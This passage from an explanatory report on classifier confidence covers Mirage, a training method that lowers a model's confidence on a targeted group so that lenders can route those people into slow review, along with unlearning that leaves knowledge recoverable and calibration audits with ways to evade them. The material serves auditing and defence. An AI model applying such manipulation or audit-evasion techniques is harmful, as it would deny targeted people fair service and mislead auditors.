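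With $\varepsilon$ at zero, accuracy in the target region collapsed, from 92 to 6 percent on CIFAR-100. The figures in the last column are close to chance, which is 33 percent with three classes, 5 with 20, 8 with 12 and 50 with two, because tiny random differences determine which class ranks highest when all have nearly the same probability. Anyone who measured accuracy on willows would notice the drop, but overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 84.0 to 82.4 percent because willows make up 1 percent of the images. Auditors therefore need results for small groups as well as for the whole population.

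With Mirage, the confidences inside and outside the targeted region still overlapped by 2 percent on the synthetic data, 12 percent on Credit and 19 percent on Adult. A single threshold would therefore let some people in the region through and send some people outside it to review.

Rabanser and colleagues obtained similar drops in confidence for other targets, including women's faces, Asian people's faces and applications for loans above 20,000 dollars. They also applied the method to a model that predicts a number instead of a class. In a small synthetic test, they made this model report a much wider margin of error for one range of inputs.

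These experiments show that the manipulation works on neural networks trained on public data. Rabanser and colleagues did not test other kinds of models, such as the scorecards and decision trees that many lenders use. They also did not study how applicants or reviewers respond, so the share of people who would give up is unknown.

### Unequal treatment without intent

Abstention can harm particular groups even when nobody has manipulated the model. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, using models that tend to rely on misleading clues. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube. These patients most need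 a diagnosis, because they may not have been treated.

On all five datasets, answering only the more confident cases raised average accuracy. The effect on the group with the lowest accuracy varied:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour, accuracy for this group fell as the model abstained more often.
- On the X-rays, on photographs of birds and on online comments, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
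- On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65 to 75 percent once the model answered only half of all cases, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent.

In the sentence test, the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points, even though both benefited.

Jones and colleagues explain these results using the margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative when the answer is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and 1 to a probability of 0.88. A threshold of 1 removes every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. Whether this helps a group depends on how many right answers remain above 1 and how many wrong answers remain below −1. The table shows the results for three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

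| Group | Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share of cases answered | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| C | −0.50 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

Group B gets fewer answers than group A, and nearly a third of the answers group B gets are still wrong. For group C, abstention removes about 78 percent of the right answers but only 55 percent of the wrong ones, because the model's most confident answers about this group are mostly wrong. With bell curves like these, abstention raises a group's accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time without it.

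The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real models did considerably worse on the worst-off group. The results were similar when the researchers measured confidence differently.

Under Mirage, the model is accurate about the targeted group but reports low confidence. In the cases that Jones and colleagues studied, the harm was unintended, and the model often made wrong predictions about the worst-off group with high confidence. Measuring accuracy by group can therefore reveal this unintended harm, but it does not detect Mirage.

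Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to perform about equally well on every group, letting the models abstain improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels for the training data, which a developer may not have.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence-based abstention disproportionately affects small groups, and that most fairness checks cover only broad categories. The Credit target above combined age, credit score and loan purpose, and covered about 2 percent of the cases, so a comparison of younger and older applicants could easily miss it. The paper proposes a method that abstains less often on small groups by relying on the larger groups they belong to where data are scarce.

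Abstention rates do not always differ between groups, however. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a mathematics question correctly. When the models abstained on 20 percent of cases overall, the rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19 and 22 percent. Rates were higher in the older year groups (22 to 29 percent) than in the younger ones (15 to 18 percent). The paper attributes this to harder questions, which would make the uncertainty genuine. A difference in abstention rates therefore does not prove unfair treatment, though it is a reason to investigate.

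### The legal position

UK law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, or because of something that corresponds to it very closely. With narrow exceptions, no motive can justify it. Indirect discrimination arises when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

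Sargeant and colleagues, who analysed abstention in lending, think an ordinary uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination. Uncertainty depends on the quality of the data, conflicting evidence and the fit of the model, so it is only loosely linked to any protected characteristic. That argument would not help a lender who used Mirage on applicants of a particular race, because race would then be the reason for the low confidence. If the lender instead targeted applicants by postcode or occupation, a claimant might have to rely on indirect discrimination.

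A lender could defend a threshold against a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that it prevents errors. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this would succeed without good evidence that reviewers decide better than the model. The lender would also have to explain why less harmful alternatives were inadequate. The argument is even weaker under Mirage. In the Credit experiment, the model classified 94 percent of the targeted applicants correctly, compared with 92 percent of all applicants, so preventing errors was no reason to single them out for review.

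Sargeant and colleagues name three alternatives to withholding uncertain predictions:

- **Recalibration.** The lender could correct the model's confidence where it doesn't match accuracy. Correcting the model as a whole may not be enough. Rabanser explains that temperature scaling hardly changes which cases rank as most confident, so if the lender reviews a fixed share of applications, mostly the same people end up in review. The correction has to address the affected group.
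- **Different thresholds for different groups.** These could equalise the share of people who go to review, but setting them by race or sex might itself raise a question of direct discrimination.
- **Selective friction.** Flagging uncertain predictions instead of hiding them, as described earlier, would limit the damage from Mirage, because the reviewer would still see when the model favours the applicant.

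Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK data protection law has given people a right to contest a significant automated decision and ask for human intervention, but only if no human was meaningfully involved. An applicant whom the model sends to a reviewer may therefore fall outside these safeguards, even though the model caused the delay. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording how uncertain the model was, whether this triggered an intervention, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the prediction. These records would also help an investigator see whether a group's applications stall because of low confidence.

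Public bodies have a further duty to look for discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken the law by failing to investigate whether its face recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove bias. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so abuse by a lender might go unnoticed until an applicant or a regulator became suspicious.

In the United States, too, a lender can break the law without refusing anyone. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a federal agency that supervises banks, lenders may not discourage applicants, apply different standards to them or give them different service because of a prohibited factor (*Consumer Compliance Examination Manual*, 2025). A checklist in the FDIC's *Compliance Examination Manual* (2012) has examiners ask whether the bank tells employees not to discourage applicants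 "by delays, discourtesy, or other means". Deliberately sending people of one race to a slow review would be a way of discouraging them by delay. Compliance Alliance's *Fair Lending Exam Process Training* lists changes to the federal credit rules on discouragement and unintended disparate impact from July 21, 2026, so the 2025 manual may be out of date on those points.

### Is there a documented case?

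No public case shows a company deliberately lowering a model's confidence to deny people a service. The closest documented dispute is *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2022), a lawsuit that homeowners filed in December 2022 over how the American insurer handles claims. They allege that State Farm's methods single out claims by Black homeowners for additional scrutiny more often than claims by white homeowners. They say that this causes delays and extra administrative hurdles, and that the company's algorithms rely on data that act as substitutes for race.

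The plaintiffs' lawyers cited a study that found racial differences in how often State Farm asked for extra information and in processing times (NPR Illinois, 2022). Chance alone would produce the first difference less than 1 percent of the time and the second less than 5 percent of the time. These percentages don't indicate how large the differences are or what caused them.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a federal judge dismissed part of the lawsuit in September 2023 but allowed a claim of disparate impact to proceed. The judge found the allegations detailed enough to pursue but did not decide whether they were true. The court later limited the first stage of evidence gathering to the algorithms that separate potentially fraudulent or complex claims from simple ones. That stage was still under way in February 2026,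 more than three years after the lawsuit began.

As in the hypothetical lender's case, people allegedly face delays and demands for documents instead of an open refusal. But the plaintiffs claim that the system has a discriminatory effect, which doesn't require intent. The program they object to also predicts fraud, and a high fraud score is different from low confidence. The case is evidence that people can suffer from unequal scrutiny and struggle to find out how an algorithm contributed to it, but it is not an example of Mirage.

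The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has done this. An applicant sees a delay but not the model's confidence, and a lender can usually keep its model secret. But a dishonest lender has simpler options, such as telling staff to work slowly on certain applications. Mirage also requires technical skill, and somebody has to specify the target region, choose the examples and run the extra training. Investigators with the power to demand documents could look for that specification in the training code and data, and ask the lender why it trained the model differently on those people.

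## Does a model that has been made uncertain still hold the answer?

A model that has been made uncertain usually still holds the answer, at least in part, and sometimes its output shows it. Under Mirage, the manipulation that could steer loan applicants into a slow review, the correct class usually keeps the highest probability, so it can be recovered by taking the top class and ignoring the confidence. The confidence is also easy to restore by multiplying the logits by a constant. For example, if two classes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, their logits differ by 0.20, and multiplying both by 15 raises the difference to 3.0 and the confidence to 0.95.

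An exactly uniform output has no top class, so whether the answer survives depends on what the earlier layers still compute.

### Why a flat output doesn't show missing knowledge

The last layer of most classifiers multiplies the final activations by a matrix of weights and adds biases to get the logits. If someone sets all these weights and biases to zero, every logit is zero and the output is uniform for any input. Ashiq and colleagues use this construction to prove that uniform outputs are always achievable, and it applies to simple feed-forward networks, ResNets and transformers. The earlier layers don't change, so a skin classifier altered in this way would still compute the same final activations for a photograph, and putting the old last layer back would restore all its original predictions.

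A network can also hide information while still giving its ordinary answers. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all logits. Suppose one activation feeds into every logit with the same weight. If it were 0 for one patient and 10 for another, the difference would not affect the output, but anyone who read the activation could tell the patients apart. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) builds a theorem on this idea. What the output reveals depends on how sensitive the last layer is to a given direction in the activations, while what the activations contain depends on the earlier layers. A developer can therefore reduce what the output reveals to zero without removing any information from the activations.

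*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared a language model's predictions on 50 real facts with its predictions on 50 invented ones, which it could hardly have memorised. Entropy was much higher on the invented facts. Methods designed to make a model forget a fact also raised entropy on that fact, so high entropy could reflect either suppression or ignorance.

### Reading the earlier layers

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested image classifiers that had been made to unlearn whole classes. One of the methods trains the network on pictures of the unwanted class with random labels, which pushes its predictions for those pictures towards uniform. After unlearning, the researchers froze the earlier layers, trained a new last layer on labelled pictures of all classes, and measured accuracy on the removed classes. As a control, they did the same with a network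 that had never been trained on those classes. The table gives the results.

| Classes removed | Original network | After unlearning | Unlearned, new last layer | Never trained on them, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 of 10 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 74.4% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of 100 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 72.1% | 60.9% |
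| Tiny ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.0% | 1.0% | 57.8% | 30.4% |

The unlearned networks recover most of their accuracy, but this must be compared with the last column. A network that has learned to recognise cats, horses and trucks has features that also help to pick out dogs, so a new last layer can learn the missing class from the labelled pictures. Only the excess over the control is evidence that something remains from the original training. That excess is 15 percentage points in the first row and 27 in the last, but it is negative in the third, so the high accuracy there is no evidence of leftover knowledge.

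Gao and colleagues also applied the random-label method to the last layer alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the removed class again fell to zero, and accuracy on the other nine classes was slightly higher than when they retrained the whole network (93.4 against 92.9 percent). Someone who saw only the predictions would judge this a success, although the earlier layers were unchanged.

Unlearning can also remove some of the information about a class from the layers before the last one. Gao and colleagues tied each class's weights in the last layer to the average activations of that class, so that training could no longer succeed by adjusting the last layer alone. With one unlearning method, a new last layer then recognised the removed CIFAR-10 class only 31 percent of the time, far below the control. The network lost about two points of accuracy on the other classes, and its own output was still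 the removed class in 13 percent of cases.

Reisizadeh and colleagues did the equivalent for language models. They trained a separate decoder on the activations of each layer, using some of the questions that a model was supposed to have forgotten, and tested it on others. When asked for the year of a party, the model answered 2004 after unlearning, but a decoder on one of the last layers produced the right answer, 2005. They found substantial leakage of this kind across three standard test collections. One unlearning method had looked robust when researchers used simple linear probes to choose among multiple-choice answers, but it leaked badly when the decoder could write free text, so a failure to recover an answer may only mean that the probe is too weak.

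These experiments removed classes or facts, whereas test-time privacy, which protects people with corrupted photos, targets individual images. The argument from the last layer still applies to test-time privacy, although the experiments' figures do not.

### Making doubt on easy questions

Hager and colleagues used the similarity between an altered model and its original in trying to train a probe to recognise a language model's wrong answers. Such a probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers. If the model answers every training question correctly, the probe learns to report high confidence on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

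Questions that strong models fail are expensive and don't stay hard. Hager and colleagues put the cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at about $120,000 for 398 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test designed to resist this problem, accuracy rose from below 10 to over 60 percent within a year of release. They therefore looked for a way to create uncertainty on easy questions, which are plentiful:

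1. Make a copy of the model that does worse on easy questions.
2. Train a probe on the copy's activations to predict which of its answers are right.
3. Apply the probe to the original model, whose answers and accuracy stay the same.

They degraded the copy in two ways. Dropout sets a random share of the values in the attention layers to zero, which adds noise. Unlearning adjusts the weights to increase the loss on 11,679 easy science questions from the SciQ dataset. It does this in small steps to keep the copy close enough to the original that a probe trained on one still works on the other.

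Both methods have a strength setting, and without hard questions there is no obvious data to tune it on. Hager and colleagues chose the setting at which the probe's confidences on easy questions varied the most. A probe that always reports 0.98 has almost no variance, while one that has learned to detect uncertainty should give a range of values. On Llama-8B, higher variance was associated with better results on hard questions. The rule can't be right in general, though, because a probe that reported 0 or 1 at random would have more variance than any useful one. They considered only a limited range of settings, which makes the rule less likely to select a probe like that.

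The probes trained on 1,000 easy questions that a smaller model had answered correctly, half from SciQ and half from a test of common sense. The three models studied, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Gemma-3-12B, got more than 90 percent of them right. The hard questions were 198 from GPQA and others from the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro. For each model and hard test, one probe read the activations before the model wrote its answer and another read them afterwards, which makes 12 settings.

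### Better calibration, little better sorting

The main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared error of the stated confidence. Dropout improved the score in 11 of the 12 settings and unlearning improved it in 10, compared with a probe trained on the unaltered model. The largest change was for Llama-8B on GPQA, where the model was right 24.7 percent of the time. The ordinary pre-answer probe had an ECE of 0.728, which corresponds to an average confidence of about 0.97. Dropout reduced the ECE to 0.275 and the Brier score from 0.719 to 0.267.

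Hager and colleagues conclude that artificial uncertainty has similar characteristics to the real kind. Their comparison is with probes that were badly overconfident, however, and almost anything that lowers confidence will beat those. A better comparison is a forecaster who ignores the question and always states the model's accuracy $a$. Its Brier score is

$$a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a).$$

At an accuracy of 24.7 percent, always predicting that rate gives a Brier score of 0.186. Both dropout probes do worse, scoring 0.267 before the answer and 0.227 after it. The table shows the same comparison for all the post-answer probes (lower is better).

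| Test | Model | Accuracy | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout | Always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Llama-8B | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 | 0.186 |
| GPQA | Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 | 0.247 |
| GPQA | Gemma-12B | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-8B | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.232 |
| MMLU-Pro | Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
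| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-12B | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.249 |

Dropout beats the constant forecast in two rows and unlearning does in one, but neither does so in any of the six pre-answer settings. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, because making it requires knowing the accuracy on hard questions, which Hager and colleagues assume is unknown. But always forecasting 50 percent requires no information and scores 0.25. Dropout beats that score in only four of the 12 settings, and unlearning in two.

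If induced doubt closely resembled real doubt, the probes should also have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, which measures this, fell with dropout in six of 12 settings and rose in the other six. Five of the six falls were in post-answer probes, which had mostly been better to begin with. Unlearning raised the AUROC in only four settings. Many of these changes are too small to interpret. With about 49 right answers among 198 questions, chance moves an AUROC by around 0.05, so the rise from 0.550 to 0.592 for Llama-8B's pre-answer dropout probe on GPQA means little. Hager and colleagues say their method is unlikely to improve this sorting much. They compare the method to recalibration without calibration data.

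The probes did learn something a constant forecast can't provide. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE, so the same Llama-8B probe must have had an average confidence of at most 0.52 on GPQA and at least 0.82 on ARC-Easy, which consists of grade-school science questions that the model mostly gets right. Always stating 24.7 percent would give a Brier score of 0.53 on ARC-Easy, compared with the probe's 0.082. The result of a smaller experiment is consistent with this. On a mixture of 200 GPQA questions and 200 ARC questions, unlearning raised the AUROC for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.687 to 0.748. The probes seem to detect that a whole set of questions is hard, which helps in deciding when to call in a reviewer, but they are much weaker at finding the errors within the set. They might also be responding to some other difference between the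 sets, such as topic or length.

### What the probes cost on easy questions

Dropout made confidence estimates less accurate where the model was reliable. On ARC-Easy, it raised the Brier score in five of six settings. Phi-4 answered 97.9 percent of these questions correctly, but dropout raised the ECE of its pre-answer probe from 0.065 to 0.267, implying an average confidence of roughly 0.71. With the 0.95 review threshold from the earlier example, many correct answers would be sent to a reviewer unnecessarily.

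Unlearning did less damage, matching or improving the Brier score in five of the six settings. In the sixth, Gemma's post-answer probe, the score worsened from 0.028 to 0.059. (The paper gives identical figures for Phi-4's two unlearning probes, so one of them may be a copying error.) Hager and colleagues note that in every setting at least one of the two methods did as well as the ordinary probe. But the method that did better on easy questions usually did worse on hard ones, so an operator has to decide which kind of question matters more.

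### Can ambiguous questions do the same job?

A simpler way to produce uncertainty is to ask questions that nobody could answer with confidence. Hager and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 questions that annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear, without altering the model. These probes improved the Brier score in only eight of the 12 settings, and their AUROC often fell sharply. For Llama-8B on GPQA after the answer, it dropped from 0.685 to 0.435, which is worse than guessing. Recognising that a question has several readings apparently does little to help recognise that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, which matches the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

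This result and the effect of the noise's position are both some evidence that the degraded copies capture more than a general lowering of confidence. When Hager and colleagues moved dropout from the attention layers to the layers that follow them, the Brier score of Llama-8B's pre-answer probe on GPQA worsened from 0.267 to 0.550. However, ambiguity did better than the other methods for Gemma's pre-answer probe on GPQA, with a Brier score of 0.257, compared with 0.585 for dropout and 0.605 for unlearning.

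### Does suppressed knowledge come back?

Besides probing the model as it stands, researchers can train it a little more and see whether the missing answers return.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested this in several language models. In one experiment, training on random labels made a 6-billion-parameter model forget 100 batches of text in sequence. Its accuracy fell from 78.9 to 0.1 percent on that text and from 65.5 to 0.4 percent on other text. Brief retraining on the forgotten text brought the two figures back to 80.8 and 65.3 percent. When the researchers repeated the unlearning with a learning rate six times as high, both accuracies again fell to about zero, but the same retraining brought them back to only 4.3 and 2.8 percent. The first model had kept what it knew and the second had lost it, although both were equally useless to a user after unlearning.

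Researchers could distinguish such cases in advance by taking measurements inside the model. Xu and colleagues studied models altered with a different unlearning method and measured how far their activations had moved from those of the original. The average distance was about 12 in a model that later recovered and 133 in one that did not.

Training a model on forgotten text can teach it that text again, so recovery is evidence that the knowledge remained only if it is faster or more complete than in a model that never had it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) made that comparison for image classifiers by training them on five pictures of a removed class. Of ten networks that had never seen the class, seven learned to recognise it, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. Networks that had unlearned it took 25 to 35 passes with one unlearning method and 15 to 16 with another,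 though one of three runs with the second method failed. With a third method, the researchers could not recover the class within their limit. With a fourth, the network labelled the class correctly after four or five passes but got every other class wrong, so it had probably just learned to give the same answer to everything.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) could often restore a removed class by adjusting only the last layer, without using any real pictures. For some unlearning methods, but not all, the recovery was greater than in a network that had never seen the class.

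The strongest evidence that language models still hold the answer comes from retraining them on data that doesn't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of invented authors, then trained it on harmless questions about different authors. The forgotten names returned. Similarity in sentence form mattered more than similarity in topic. Rewording the questions used for unlearning in many ways beforehand made the names much less likely to return.

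In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied personal details that a model had learned but that had become harder to elicit after ordinary further training. Training the model again, on text it had generated itself, raised the share of recovered details from 42 to 63 percent. As a control, they gave the same training to a matched model that had never seen the details, and it produced no gain. The effect was much weaker when the researchers had first deliberately made the model unlearn the details, so unlearning removes some of what would otherwise come back.

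Lasting removal seems possible, but with a loss of accuracy on other material. Xu and colleagues found that after one removal method, training on unrelated text raised accuracy on the forgotten material only from 27.8 to 31.5 percent, compared with 78.9 percent originally. The model also lost 14 points of accuracy on everything else, and the further training did not include the forgotten text itself. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model to defeat their own decoders. After further training, 19 percent less of the forgotten knowledge could be recovered from it than from a model protected by an earlier method with the same purpose, but removal was still far from complete.

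People who download an open-weight classifier often train it further on their own data. A clinic that adapted the protected skin classifier to a new camera might therefore unintentionally make it confident about the distorted birthmark again without noticing. None of these studies tested that case, so a provider who relies on induced uncertainty to protect people should test it before release.

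## How can a test find misplaced confidence and induced uncertainty?

An auditor can look for both faults by comparing a classifier's confidence with its accuracy on labelled cases. Confidence far above accuracy is misplaced. If confidence is far below accuracy, someone may have lowered it on purpose. The result depends heavily on how the auditor chooses and groups the cases.

### What to settle before the test

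An auditor who sets the rules after seeing the results could pass or fail almost any model. The auditor should therefore choose the inputs, the confidence score, the tolerated gap and the data source before running the test.

The reference dataset should contain inputs that resemble the cases the model will judge, including unfamiliar ones. If all the examples come from the same source as the training data, the dataset has no out-of-distribution inputs, and the test can't reveal misplaced confidence on them. Some unfamiliar inputs, like the keratoses in the skin study, have no correct class, so the auditor has to decide beforehand to count every answer about them as wrong.

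The test must examine the score that determines who gets an answer. A lender might show the auditor its softmax probabilities but send applications to review based on how much several networks disagree. The probabilities could then be perfectly calibrated even if the reviews were unfair.

The meaning of a tolerated gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how the test bins its cases. A single bin compares only average confidence with overall accuracy, but when the test uses a hundred bins, many of them hold too few cases to measure the gap.

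Rabanser and colleagues allow either the company or the auditor to supply the test data. The company already has suitable records, but it could leave out the people it targets, so the researchers suggest using its data in less adversarial settings, such as quality checks in hospitals. An auditor's own data cost more to collect, and the company must commit to its model before seeing them. Otherwise, it could train the model to behave well on exactly those cases.

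Lending is harder to audit because a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If lowered confidence has driven most of the targeted applicants away, the lender's records contain few outcomes for them, so the auditor may need records from before the manipulation or from another lender.

### How small groups disappear

Opposite errors can cancel inside a bin and hide miscalibration on whole groups. Suppose a bin holds 200 loan decisions at a confidence of 0.85, 100 about younger applicants and 100 about older ones. If the model is right about 95 of the younger applicants and 75 of the older ones, its overall accuracy is 85 percent. The bin shows no gap between confidence and accuracy, although the model is ten points underconfident about younger applicants and ten points overconfident about older ones.

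A dishonest lender could arrange this on purpose. In the Credit experiment on Mirage, the technique for lowering confidence in a target region, the model classified about 94 percent of the targeted applicants correctly while training pushed its confidence towards 0.60. To hide that gap of 0.34, the lender would need other cases at 0.60 that the model gets right less than 60 percent of the time. The hardest cases for a two-class model are those it gets right half the time, and each of these at 0.60 offsets only 0.10. Hiding the roughly 190 targeted applicants among the 9,000 reference cases would take about 660 such cases. A model that makes about 740 errors might have that many, but Rabanser and colleagues did not test this evasion.

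Measuring calibration separately for each group prevents the cancellation. Researchers call calibration on every group in a chosen collection multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) defines the error for a collection $G$ as

$$\max_{g \in G} \sum_{v} \Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(X) = v\}\,(v - Y)\bigr]\Bigr|,$$

where $g(X)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, $p(X)$ is the predicted probability and $Y$ is the outcome. Without groups, a lender could meet the standard by assigning every applicant the average repayment rate.

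Even this formula understates errors on small groups, because it weights each group by its share of the cases. The willows in the CIFAR-100 experiment made up 1 percent of the images. At 92 percent accuracy and a target confidence of 0.19, they would have a gap of 0.73 but add only about 0.007 to the weighted error. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also computes the expected calibration error (ECE) within each group and reports the worst result.

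Small groups also require large samples. A random sample of 5,000 cases contains, on average, 50 members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. Fifty cases are enough to notice a gap of 0.34. But if the model classifies 90 percent of the group correctly, the measured accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a gap of 0.03 would go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to three points takes about 380 members, or 38,000 random cases. An auditor who samples the group directly needs only 380 cases, but has to know which group to sample.

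### Testing a secret model

A company may refuse to give an auditor its model because the model is a trade secret. But if it sends only a list of outputs, it could invent them. Rabanser and colleagues' Confidential Guardian addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a standard illustration, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her, she could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

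Confidential Guardian does something similar with numbers. For each secret number $x$, the company holds the number and a tag $t$, while the auditor holds two keys, $k$ and $\Delta$, such that

$$t = k + \Delta x.$$

With $k = 5$, $\Delta = 7$ and $x = 3$, the tag is 26. If the company later claims that $x$ was 4, it needs the tag 33, which it can't work out without knowing $\Delta$. (The real scheme uses remainders after division by a prime, and so many possible keys that guessing is hopeless.) The auditor learns nothing about $x$ from the keys. The sum of two tags is also a valid tag for the sum of the two numbers, so the auditor can check totals without seeing the numbers behind them. Checking calibration mostly involves checking totals.

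The test has four steps.

1. The company commits to its model by fixing the weights in this way, so that it can't change them later.
2. It runs the model on every reference case and proves that each output comes from the committed weights. The outputs stay secret.
3. It proves which confidence bin each case belongs to and updates three secret totals for that bin: the number of cases $n$, the sum of the confidences $S$ and the number of correct answers $R$.
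4. It proves for each bin that $|R - S| \le \alpha n$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated gap. The auditor learns only whether every bin passed.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.03 and a bin holds 200 cases with an average confidence of 0.55, so $S$ is 110. If 180 answers are correct, the difference is 70. The limit is 6, so the model fails.

The proof covers only the reference dataset, so a lender could pass with one model and use another on its applicants. To rule this out, the lender would have to attach a proof to every real decision, based on the same commitment, and show that it sent applications to review according to the stated rule.

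### Results on five datasets

Rabanser and colleagues compared calibration with and without Mirage for the five models described earlier. They had calibrated the honest models by temperature scaling. The last column gives the difference between accuracy and confidence in the bin where Mirage placed its targets.

| Dataset | Reference cases | ECE, honest | ECE, manipulated | Gap in the targeted bin, manipulated |
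|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 420 | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.585 |
| UTKFace | 4,741 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Credit | 9,000 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Adult | 9,769 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.092 |

The manipulation at least doubled the ECE on every dataset, but whether an auditor would notice depends on the limit they set. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, the honest and manipulated versions get the same verdict on all five datasets. Both pass on Credit and Adult and fail on the other three.

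A limit of 0.02 would separate the two versions on Credit and Adult, and a limit of 0.10 would do so on CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, but no single limit works for all four. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because its success varies between networks. In Rabanser's thesis, it reduced the ECE of a simple network on CIFAR-100 from 0.142 to 0.008, but that of a ResNet-18 only from 0.052 to 0.045. Rabanser and colleagues recommend first measuring how well honest models do on the task, and their results suggest this step is essential.

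The reported rise in ECE on CIFAR-100, 0.116, is hard to explain. When the confidence of one case changes, the case leaves one bin and joins another, and each of these moves changes the ECE by at most $1/N$ in a dataset of $N$ cases. Willows are 1 percent of the images, so changing only their confidence could raise the ECE by at most 0.02, and the intended drop in confidence should raise it by about 0.007. Either the extra training changed the model's confidence on many other images, or the researchers computed the ECE differently. If the training did affect other images, a more careful owner could raise the ECE much less. On UTKFace, where the targets are 23 percent of the faces, the same calculation gives a rise of 0.09, close to the reported 0.106.

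### A limit for every bin

The suggested range is for the ECE, but the published protocol applies its limit to each bin separately, which is much stricter. The manipulated Credit and Adult models, with gaps of 0.114 and 0.092, fail this test at a limit of 0.03.

The honest image models also fail the test. The ECE is a weighted average of the bin gaps, so a model with an ECE of 0.066 must have at least one bin with a gap of at least 0.066. Rabanser and colleagues do not report bin gaps for the honest Credit and Adult models, so it is unclear whether they would pass.

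An honest model can also fail the test by chance. If a bin holds 100 cases at a confidence of 0.55, the gap between a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy and its confidence will exceed a limit of 0.03 about half the time. If the bin holds a single case, the gap is 0.45 when the answer is right and 0.55 when it is wrong, so the model always fails. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to account for sampling error when choosing the limit, but the protocol does not adjust for bin size. An auditor could merge sparse bins or widen the limit for them. Measuring accuracy to within three percentage points at a confidence of 0.55 takes about 1,060 cases in that bin.

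Any tolerance also leaves room for abuse just below the threshold for review. Suppose a lender reviews every application with a confidence below 0.92, and its model is correct for 94 percent of the applicants in some group. If the lender reports a confidence of 0.915 for all of them, the whole group goes to review, though the gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.025. The auditor should look especially closely at confidences just below the lender's threshold.

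For the same reason, an owner can make the manipulation harder to find by weakening it. Mirage's parameter $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the output favours the correct class. When Rabanser and colleagues raised it from 0.15 to 0.80 on CIFAR-100, the target confidence for willows rose from 0.19 to 0.81, and the ECE fell from 0.182 to 0.068, almost the same as the honest model's 0.066. The confidences of willows and other images then overlapped by 26 percent instead of 5, so the owner had less control over which images the model rejected. But with a confidence threshold of 0.85, the owner could still withhold many answers about willows. The calibration gap in the targeted bin was 0.122, so only a test of individual bins had much chance of finding the manipulation.

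### Missing the target region

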